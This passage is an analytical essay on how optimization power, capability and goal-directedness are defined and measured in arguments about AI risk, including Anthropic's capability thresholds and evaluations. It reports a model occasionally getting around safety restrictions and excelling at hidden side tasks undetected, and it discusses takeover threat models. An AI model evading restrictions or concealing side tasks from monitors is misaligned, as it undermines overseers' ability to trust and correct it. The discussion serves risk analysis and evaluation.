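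A commenter replied that if Filan only wanted his side to win, failing to hand over to Shin was a shortcoming. This would be fair if Filan knew Shin was there. The commenter admitted that false beliefs are a problem, and gave the example of Alice, who has spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. Alice loves paintings, so she presses it regularly. An observer who inferred her preferences from the results would conclude that she hates art. An observer could make the same mistake about an AI system that is wrong about the effects of its actions, and would then mispredict what the system does once it learns the truth.

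### Averaging over every environment

Other theorists have tried to measure something broader than a single result. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that sends it observations and rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which by assumption never exceeds 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards across every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

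One of their sample environments is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, always guessing one is the best strategy and succeeds half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Adding up an agent's scores across many such environments rewards flexibility. Deep Blue can only play chess, so it gets a very low score, below that of a crude program that records which actions have worked in the past.

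Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from success. In another of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets each note by saying "yes", but at the thirteenth note the questioner shoots anyone who says it. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Yudkowsky's measure is based on the outcome a process reaches, so it would give the survivor a higher score.

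Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness worked on an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and noted that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. The length of a description also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but admitted they had no elegant solution. As with the base measure, someone has to choose how to weight the environments. Legg and Hutter justify their choice by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to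 Occam's razor.

The formula also covers only reward-seeking agents, which is why Muehlhauser and Helm wanted something broader. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would ignore rewards for anything else, so it could score badly in most environments while being extremely good at turning the actual world into paperclips. This is a serious gap for the risk argument, because a machine with a low average score across all possible environments could still be very powerful in the real one.

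### Recovery from interference

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) measures how well a process withstands interference instead of how improbable its result is. In Flint's definition, an optimizing system tends to move from a broad range of starting states, its "basin of attraction", toward a smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way.

A computer program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess is one example. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still arrive at the right answer. Builders working on a house are another example, because if a vandal removes a wall overnight, they put it back the next day. Billiard balls moving around a table do not qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because a push sends it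 permanently into a new orbit.

A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies as an optimizing system, but only weakly. It will get there from anywhere in the valley, but a barrier would stop it. Adding a robot designed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system much more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. It also makes the system fragile in new ways, since a small change to the robot's memory could disable the robot or make it carry the ball uphill. Flint calls the ease of redirecting a system this way "retargetability", and robots have far more of it than balls in valleys, which have almost none.

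The bottle cap fails Flint's test because water that gets out does not tend to go back in. Flint's answer about the liver is less direct. A person earning money is part of an optimizing system, but Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask which part of the system is doing the optimizing, just as it would be to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. That answer is reasonable for a liver, but less helpful to someone who, like Filan, wants to know whether a particular program is an optimizer.

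Flint's idea fits the premise about control well, because people who try to stop a machine are a source of interference. However, it does not yield a single number, because a system can withstand one kind of disturbance and fail under another, and someone has to decide which kinds matter. *Defining optimization* also lists a common difficulty with such definitions, which is that very simple physical systems count as optimizers if they settle into a stable state. Flint accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree.

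### The search for a better formula

Yudkowsky's score uses only the order of outcomes, not the distance between them. Coming second out of three seems more of an achievement if the second outcome is nearly as good as the first than if it is nearly as bad as the third. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include these distances by using a utility function. Utility, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, has no natural zero or unit, so a good measure should not change when the scale does. Measuring utility from the worst possible outcome solves this, but then adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can make the score arbitrarily low.

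The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (August 2023), lists seven requirements for a measure of how much an action optimizes:

1. Small changes in the inputs produce only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. An action that leaves expected utility (average utility, weighted by probability) where it was scores zero.
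5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. The score of an uncertain result is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.
7. The measure is "interesting and not weird".

The paper proves that any measure meeting the first six criteria is just expected utility on some chosen scale. It seeks a more informative measure, so it treats the proof as moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven. Yudkowsky's original score fails the first, fourth and fifth.

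Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the sixth requirement. In his version, an action's score is the smallest disturbance to the default that would have done at least as well. Any disturbance beyond that earns no credit. This version meets the other five requirements, and the paper describes it as interesting and not obviously weird.

A commenter questioned the fourth and fifth requirements with the example of someone who wants money and could either take a menial job or commit an armed robbery and get away with it. If the job pays more, it gets the higher score, although the robbery is much harder to pull off. Someone replied that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit. The exchange shows that people want the measure to reflect both how difficult a result was and how desirable it was, but a difficult result isn't always a desirable one. The authors doubted whether the search for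 a formula was worthwhile. They suggested that utility functions might already be the right concept, and that the search might do better to start from a clear use for the formula.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a goal explains what a system does, rather than how much the system achieves. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, works as follows:

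1. Choose the decisions to explain and a goal that might explain them.
2. For every level of success at that goal, construct the most random behavior that would achieve it. This gives a model of an agent pursuing the goal at each level of competence.
3. Find the model that best predicts the system's actual decisions.
4. Subtract how well a uniformly random guess would have predicted them. The difference is the score.

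In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and one side has cheese. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. With natural logarithms, the same calculation gives these scores:

| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because neither pattern looks like an accident. The measure is also zero for any goal that the system's decisions cannot affect, and rescaling the utility function does not change it.

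The researchers tried the measure in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. As the agent's moves became more random, its score fell toward zero. They then made the goal larger and so easier to reach. Even an agent that played perfectly now scored lower, because its success was weaker evidence that it was aiming at anything. When the researchers instead scored the agent against whichever goal best fitted its behavior, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal area.

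MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their measure of goal-directedness. The score depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation counts as perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would mean little. If the observer overlooks the system's real goal, the score can be misleadingly low. Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. The calculation may be impractical for large systems.

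Later work concentrates on language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means it used them fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks will build a poor tower, but can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures how often an agent moving through a grid takes the best available step. The agent's accuracy fell as the grids got bigger and had more obstacles.

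These measures are a useful complement to optimization power, but they can't replace it, because even a harmless agent, such as a mouse that always finds its cheese, can get the highest possible score.

### Whether a rough ordering is enough

The premise about control compares a machine with the people who would try to stop it. For that comparison, knowing which side would win is more useful than knowing how many bits of optimization power each has. A participant in *How to measure optimisation power* suggested putting several optimizers in a room and seeing which is left at the end. The resulting ranking would be useful if contests between systems of similar rank were uncertain and a system of much higher rank nearly always won. Chess ratings work this way, and they predict results well even though calculating them requires no theory of chess skill.

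A ranking like this avoids several of the problems with measuring in bits. It needs no base measure, because the opponent provides the comparison, and a calculator doesn't rank higher for solving easy problems. But people can't safely hold a contest between a machine and humanity to find out whether the machine would win, so they need safer tests whose results predict the outcome.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) says that agency still lacks a mathematical definition, and suggests that researchers can meanwhile measure an AI system's "time horizon", the highest task difficulty at which it succeeds about half the time. This measure can rank systems without defining goals or beliefs, but it doesn't show what a system will use its abilities for. The paper gives the example of a drone, which can deliver a pizza or a bomb.

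A rough ordering would therefore be enough to support the claim that a machine is too powerful to control, if the tests cover the abilities that would decide a real conflict. Neither a rough ordering nor an exact number of bits could support the premise that most goals conflict with human survival. "Optimization power" is still clearer than "intelligence", because people who disagree about a score can trace their disagreement to a particular base measure or preference ordering. But the formula doesn't specify either one, and it doesn't guarantee a single ranking of systems. One system might be better at persuading people and another at breaking into computers, so which is more powerful would depend on the contest.

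## Why others speak of capability or competence

To measure a machine's optimization power, we must first specify what it prefers. A tester can measure capability without knowing the system's preferences. The tester chooses a task and a standard of success, such as winning at chess or finding a flaw in a piece of software, and checks whether the system meets it. The system may never use the ability, or may use it for a hospital and later for thieves. The separate premise about goals can therefore concern the people who control a system as well as the system itself.

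"Competence" lies somewhere in between, because the word assumes that a system has an objective but not which one.

### Good decisions and wrong objectives

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and coauthor of a standard AI textbook, described the risk in terms of decisions. The research group AI Impacts, in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, quotes his remark that the main concern is not "spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he means expected utility, on a scale that the designer presumably chose, so a decision that rates very highly on that scale can still be terrible by everyone else's standards.

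Russell then adds two claims. The first is instrumental convergence again. The second is that the scale may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. This second claim is more modest than the orthogonality thesis because it is about what designers are likely to get wrong, not which minds are possible.

Russell also explains why a small omission from an objective can matter. If a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a factory makes 10 units a day, plus 2 more for every tonne of waste it dumps in a river, up to 100 tonnes. A machine whose objective counts only units will dump all 100 tonnes. If the objective also subtracted 3 for each tonne, the machine would dump none. Russell's "often" is important because the machine goes to the extreme only when dumping raises output.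 If the waste made no difference to output, its objective would not favor dumping.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell uses the word "intelligent" but defines it in terms of objectives. He calls machines intelligent to the extent that "their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives", and beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. He sees the problem as giving a machine a fixed objective, so making the machine less capable is not the only remedy. He proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are initially uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it was about to do something they would not like.

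In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell looks for the best possible program for a given machine and class of environments, taking into account that the world changes while the machine calculates. Ability in this sense is relative to the machine and its environments. He suggests starting with very restricted machines and environments, for which researchers can solve the problem.

Stephen Hawking gave the idea its best-known form in 2015, while answering questions from the public on Reddit. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote, in an answer reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. His example was a person in charge of a hydroelectric project, who may have nothing against ants and still flood an anthill. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a dangerous machine would have to hate people. But Hawking's warning applies only if the machine's goals "aren't aligned with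 ours", and the contrast with malice gives no reason to expect misaligned goals.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, uses the same contrast in *Life 3.0* (2017), where he defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". He answers people who doubt that machines can have goals with the example of a heat-seeking missile. The simplest explanation of the missile's path is that it is trying to hit a target, and a person it is chasing doesn't need to know whether it feels a sense of purpose.

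Unlike Legg and Hutter, Tegmark does not reduce ability to one number. A program that plays only chess and a program that plays only Go are good at different things, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. A third program is more intelligent than both only if it is at least as good at every goal and better at one or more. Most pairs of real systems would fail this test, since each would do something better than the other. Anyone who calls a machine more capable than humanity must therefore show that it passes this test or argue that some tasks matter more than others.

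### An explosion without "intelligence"

The philosopher David Chalmers showed that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion can also do without a general measure of ability. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he first gives a version that assumes intelligence exists and that people can measure it. Then he drops the assumption and asks for three things instead:

1. A "self-amplifying cognitive capacity", which he calls G. When a system has more of it, the system's ability to create others with G rises at least in proportion.
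2. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
3. Some other capacity that people care about, H, is correlated with G, so that a large enough rise in G always brings at least a small rise in H.

If all three hold and nothing gets in the way, both G and H explode. Chalmers's example for G is programming ability, and H might be some specific kind of reasoning. Suppose human programmers have a G of 100 and can build a system with 110. That system can build one with 121, which can build one with about 133, and after 25 rounds G passes 1,000.

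However, the argument doesn't guarantee that H will grow quickly. If H rose by 1% each time G doubled, G would have to double about 70 times for H to double once, making G more than 10^20 times as high as at the start. G could easily run into a physical limit long before that.

Chalmers points out that many of the capacities people care about, including the capacity to take over the world, may not amplify themselves. It is a separate question for each whether it would increase along with a capacity that does. He also treats a machine's values separately. A view associated with David Hume agrees with the orthogonality thesis, while a view associated with Immanuel Kant holds that a sufficiently rational machine might come to behave morally. An explosion in programming ability would not show which view was right.

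### Capability, planning and awareness

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, separated the premises more thoroughly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His argument concerns systems with three properties. "Advanced capability" means they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that give people significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion. "Agentic planning" means they "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", using models of the world. "Strategic awareness" means those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people.

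A system can have any of these properties without the others. One that designs excellent engines on request may have no plans of its own, and AlphaZero plans many moves ahead without any strategic awareness. Carlsmith's argument also does not require a machine that is better than people at everything, because he specifies which tasks matter. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues that a very large number of roughly human-level systems could be enough, even if none were better than the best humans.

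Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in his argument, assuming that all the earlier ones hold:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build systems with all three properties at a reasonable cost. | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
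| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

The product is about 5%, though in 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Dividing the argument into steps lets a critic dispute one and accept the rest. For example, someone can grant that machines will outdo the best scientists and still think it fairly easy to give them acceptable goals. But small changes to the steps can change the result a lot. If every step were ten percentage points more likely (with the last one certain), the product would rise from about 5% to about 13%.

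### Steering and wanting

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering it". This definition doesn't specify what a machine will steer toward, so they address that separately. They argue that training rewards a machine for what it does, but engineers can't choose the preferences it develops. Similarly, evolution favored ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories.

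They see having goals as closely tied to capability, though, and treat only the content of those goals as an open question. In their view, training a machine to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to act as though it wants things, because persistently pursuing an outcome is a good way to reach it. A chess engine, for example, defends its queen as stubbornly as a person who cares about winning.

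Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks engineers can build a capable machine without giving it goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues treat "intelligence", "goal-directedness" and "affordances" as separate ingredients of an agent, where affordances are its means of acting, such as a bank account, an internet connection or a robot arm. A highly intelligent machine with no goals would be much less dangerous than an agent, and so would a goal-directed machine that could not affect anything outside its own memory.

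Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have much of the first ingredient and as little as possible of the second. It is meant to "explain the world from observations" and answer questions with probabilities. It could also guard other systems by estimating how likely an action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

The design only works if a machine can be highly intelligent without being goal-directed, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. It also depends on what users do. Even if the machine isn't an agent, it becomes part of one when a user repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve a goal and carries out each answer.

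### Capability thresholds

AI developers have adopted the term "capability" in their safety rules. Some have published frameworks that, according to the industry's Frontier Model Forum, specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One way to test for such a capability is to have novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with an AI model and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates.

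The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a detailed example. It sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could take the place of one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

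Footnotes to the policy make this more exact. "Few" means something like hundreds of specialists. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs from leading programs. "Otherwise" refers to a world in which the team had only the best AI models of 2023. This last note specifies what would have happened by default, as a base measure does for optimization power. By contrast, President Trump gave federal agencies no new test when he ordered them in September 2026 to call AI "Super Intelligence". Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that he left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

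Anthropic recommends that, at each threshold, developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. The company does not commit to following all of these recommendations itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, distinguishes them from measures that Anthropic promises to take whatever its competitors do.

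In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes the main evidence. Participants had 16 hours for a scenario involving either rare earths or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 27 of the 32 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers of only superficial relevance and overestimating how new an idea was.

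An earlier model's test results varied widely between tasks. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, the model scored 0.58 on virology questions, while human experts averaged 0.221. In an exercise about protecting crops from disease, graders could not reliably tell the plans of specialist teams from those of generalists who also had the model's help. But the biologists who tried the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, where 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert, and one of the three chemists gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that poor strategic judgment and a lack of new ideas kept the model below CB-2. An average of these scores would have been less useful than knowing which were low.

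### What a threshold test can establish

None of this requires a theory of intelligence. If teams with a model can do something dangerous that similar teams without it cannot, the model has contributed that ability, whether or not it really understands biology. Critics who deny that language models think can still accept the result, and can check it by repeating the test.

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, at least under the conditions of the test, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or more computing time. Anthropic gave many of its testers a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards, because a refusal would have looked like inability. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed.

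A test can also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to retire one automated biology test because it increasingly doubts that a high score means the model's designs would work in a laboratory. Someone also has to decide what result is high enough. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the decision on CB-2 but wanted to know what number would have changed it. He doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

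People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold that was stated as a number in advance. Another threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that the model was below the threshold, citing METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

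Whether 1.9 is nearly 2 depends on what the figure measures. Anthropic's policy refers to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity, and notes that doubling productivity need not double the pace. If more computing power and better algorithms normally made training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times as effective, which is two years' improvement in one.

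Measurement may be getting harder as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude this about the abilities that matter for AI research. Developers could instead limit a quantity they already track for every model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies use pretraining loss. Each company would agree not to go past a given level until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached some milestone.

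Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts:

loss = average of log2(1 ÷ probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a loss of 3 bits per word. Raising that probability to one in four lowers the loss to 2 bits. Researchers often express the loss as "perplexity", the number of equally likely words that a model would have to choose among to have the same loss. The perplexity is 8 in the first case and 4 in the second.

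Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, loss captures predicting but very little of steering. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do and what they tend to do.

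Weapons thresholds can ignore the model's own tendencies because a person supplies the goal. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for misaligned systems, which applies when a system has wide access to sensitive assets, people rely on it heavily, and it has a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own and conceal what it is doing. Such a system could commit sabotage "if directed toward this goal", whether or not anyone intended that. According to the policy, the case that such a system is safe can rest on evidence that it lacks the ability to do irreversible damage, evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage people, or some combination of these with monitoring and restrictions.

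However, a developer can't gather the two kinds of evidence independently. Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, always to finish a user's task and not for some purpose of the model's own. But the same model was among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company took as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. As models get better at concealment, developers can infer less from a clean record about what the models are inclined to do.

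## The objection that the new words assume what must be shown

If optimization power means the ability to bring about preferred outcomes, then a powerful enough optimizer gets what it prefers by definition. Similarly, a fast enough runner will win the race, but knowing this doesn't help us find out who is running. Critics think statements like these account for much of the appeal of replacing "intelligence" with terms such as "optimization power."

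This is also why the premise about control became easier to grant in the new wording. But we can't conclude anything from the reworded premise about any machine engineers might build until someone shows that the machine is a powerful optimizer.

Yudkowsky's measure also explains success poorly, because it scores outcomes that have already happened. Suppose a machine takes over a power grid despite its operators' efforts, and an observer calculates that the default chance of this was one in a million, or about 20 bits. Saying that the machine succeeded because it had 20 bits of optimization power only repeats that it succeeded. To predict the takeover, the observer would have needed other evidence, such as the machine's record of breaking into protected systems.

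The term can still be useful. We judge runners' speed by their past times, and those times help to predict future races. Muehlhauser and Helm's version of optimization power, expected success across many goals, could likewise help to predict success if success at some goals made success at others more likely. But that is an empirical claim, which no definition can establish.

### A new name and the burden of proof

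In a forum discussion of the phrase "really powerful optimization process", one participant complained that it assumed the conclusion. If people disagree about whether the Moon is made of Gouda, the participant wrote, it doesn't help to call it the "Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball". The participant thought an impartial observer would see the new phrase as a sneaky attempt to shift the burden of proof onto anyone who doubted the danger, but admitted that this worry might be excessive.

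Others replied that the phrase was only meant to have fewer misleading connotations, and that one can introduce a concept without claiming that anything fits it. One added that if "intelligence" makes people imagine something humanlike, "powerful artificial intelligence" is the more specific description and so requires more assumptions.

The reply is right if the phrase names a hypothetical class of systems. Renaming the Moon, by contrast, makes a claim about it, because everyone can already point to the Moon. The complaint is fair, though, when people use the phrase for whatever AI systems laboratories end up building, because those systems may not be powerful optimizers of anything outside themselves.

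Another participant explained how the word "optimizer" could encourage this mistake. A program that designs airplane wings might run a fluid simulation an enormous number of times and keep the best design. It optimizes a simulated wing. A machine optimizing things in the real world couldn't run that many trials, so it would need a good model of the world, which is much harder to build than a wing simulator. The participant suggested calling the hypothetical machine "scary AI" and agreeing that it is, "by definition, scary".

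The same participant imagined an agent that wants to finish a job while disturbing the world as little as possible. A more able version would find plans that disturb the world less, so it would look like a weaker optimizer to anyone judging by visible effects. Yudkowsky's formula gives the more able agent a higher score, because finishing the job with little disturbance is a smaller target than finishing it in any way at all. Still, the example shows that "powerful" can mislead people who take it to mean "having large effects".

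### Goertzel's doubts about optimization

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who leads the open-source project OpenCog, expects machines to far surpass people but doubts that "optimization" will describe them well. He debated this with Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, and Muehlhauser defined it as efficient cross-domain optimization. The definitions are similar, and neither restricts what the goals are. Yet Goertzel felt that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that "stupid" in this sense was not the opposite of "intelligent" as either of them had defined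 it. Goertzel took this as insisting that everyone accept Muehlhauser's view of what intelligence ultimately is.

Muehlhauser answered that he had merely stipulated his definition of "intelligence" and that they could drop the word. They could instead ask whether a machine with a vastly superhuman capacity for cross-domain optimization and a utility function that favored Mickey Mouse shapes would decide to change that function. He thought this unlikely.

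Dropping the word "intelligence" helped here, because it turned a dispute about meaning into a question about what a machine would do. But the question assumes a machine that acts on a utility function, and Goertzel suspected that no highly intelligent machine could be driven strictly by explicit goals. He reasoned that pursuing explicit goals takes much more computing than many other intelligent processes, so a real system would rely partly on processes that don't refer to its goals, and might naturally drift away from some goals and toward others. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and said that Muehlhauser's institute had none for the opposite view.

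In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser suggested that the word "intelligence" was getting in his and Goertzel's way, and proposed speaking instead of "optimization power" across a very broad range of preference orderings and environments. He thought they agreed that machines with vastly more of it than humans would arrive in the next century or two. Goertzel did not agree. He compared describing a superhuman mind as an "optimization power" to a dog describing a human as an "eating and mating power", which would be right about part of human life but miss most of the rest.

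Muehlhauser treated Goertzel's agreement about "intelligence" as agreement about "optimization". Goertzel accepted that superhuman intelligence was coming, but not that it would consist of optimizing, so the premise about feasibility needed a new argument once the wording changed. Goertzel's comparison still leaves room for concern, because a dog that understands only that humans eat can predict that they will take food, and a crude description of a machine might be enough to predict one dangerous thing about it.

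Goertzel (2015), reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, concentrates on the difference between what is possible and what is probable. In his example, thermodynamics allows a person's head to reassemble itself spontaneously into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody worries about it. The orthogonality thesis is likewise a claim about what is possible in principle, and Goertzel asks which goals will accompany which kinds of intelligence in the machines people actually build. He also doubts that "level of intelligence" is well defined, since one kind of mind may suit some goals and be very bad at others. Instrumental convergence is supposed to hold for a "broad spectrum" of agents, but he thinks nobody knows enough to say whether that means 90% of them or 0.01%.

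His most useful point is that engineers design and teach minds rather than picking them at random, and that the machines then develop through contact with people and the physical world. This matters for the premise that most orderings put outcomes with no living humans at the top. Even if that were true of 999 orderings in every 1,000, the share among machines that people build could be far lower, or higher, depending on how well the builders choose. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the related complaint that many readers take "orthogonality" to mean "not correlated", and so mistake a claim about what could exist for a much stronger claim about what to expect.

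Goertzel prefers "open-ended intelligence", an idea he takes from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas. On this view, an intelligent system keeps reorganizing itself and revising its goals, as children do when they come to care about fundamentally different things. Weinbaum concludes that a system's competence and goals develop together and can't seriously be separated. Goertzel adds that a machine free to create successors unlike itself would probably beat one that had to preserve its utility function.

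If this is right, a paperclip maximizer might not remain one for long. But its new goals need not favor human welfare, and a contest won by whichever machine builds the most powerful successors could go very badly for people. Goertzel himself thinks a human-level machine with friendly goals would probably stop pursuing them eventually if it could modify itself freely. He hopes to build machines that are cooperative by nature, but his case for this rests on intuition.

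A commenter on the second dialogue argued that Goertzel's opponents had accepted a burden of proof they didn't need to accept. The commenter said that nobody knows which goals are compatible with very great optimizing power, so anyone who claims that such power leads toward good values should have to show it. Someone else soon argued that evolution and game theory favor large-scale cooperation, and the first commenter welcomed this as the kind of specific argument that Goertzel's side should have to give.

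Not knowing what a superhuman machine would optimize for is a good reason not to infer kindness from its power, but it is an equally good reason to doubt Muehlhauser's statement that the machine would "almost certainly" optimize for something people don't want. He supported that statement by saying that human wants are complex, fragile and poorly understood. This is a reason to expect engineers to have trouble, but how much trouble is a question about engineering.

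### Two premises that may not fit together

Müller and Cannon accept each of the risk argument's two premises on a charitable reading, but object to its logic. The first premise, which they call the singularity claim, is that people could realistically build a superintelligent AI and would not be able to control it. This seems to be about general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so readers imagine a mind like their own with greater abilities of every kind. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to given goals. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. This is so even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, because what is true of the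 part that finds means may not be true of a whole mind that can also think about ends.

The obvious repair is to use one meaning throughout. Müller and Cannon argue that each way of doing this makes one of the premises false:

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Singularity claim | Orthogonality thesis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General in the first premise, instrumental in the second | True | True | The conclusion doesn't follow |
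| General in both | True | False | One premise fails |
| Instrumental in both | False | True | One premise fails |

The first case is general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them on ethical grounds, so a mind that far exceeds theirs should be able to do so too. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think that this was a waste of a life. A defender of the orthogonality thesis might say that intelligent agents can't or wouldn't reflect on their goals, that they would never revise them, or that they would revise them without acting on the change. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the change.

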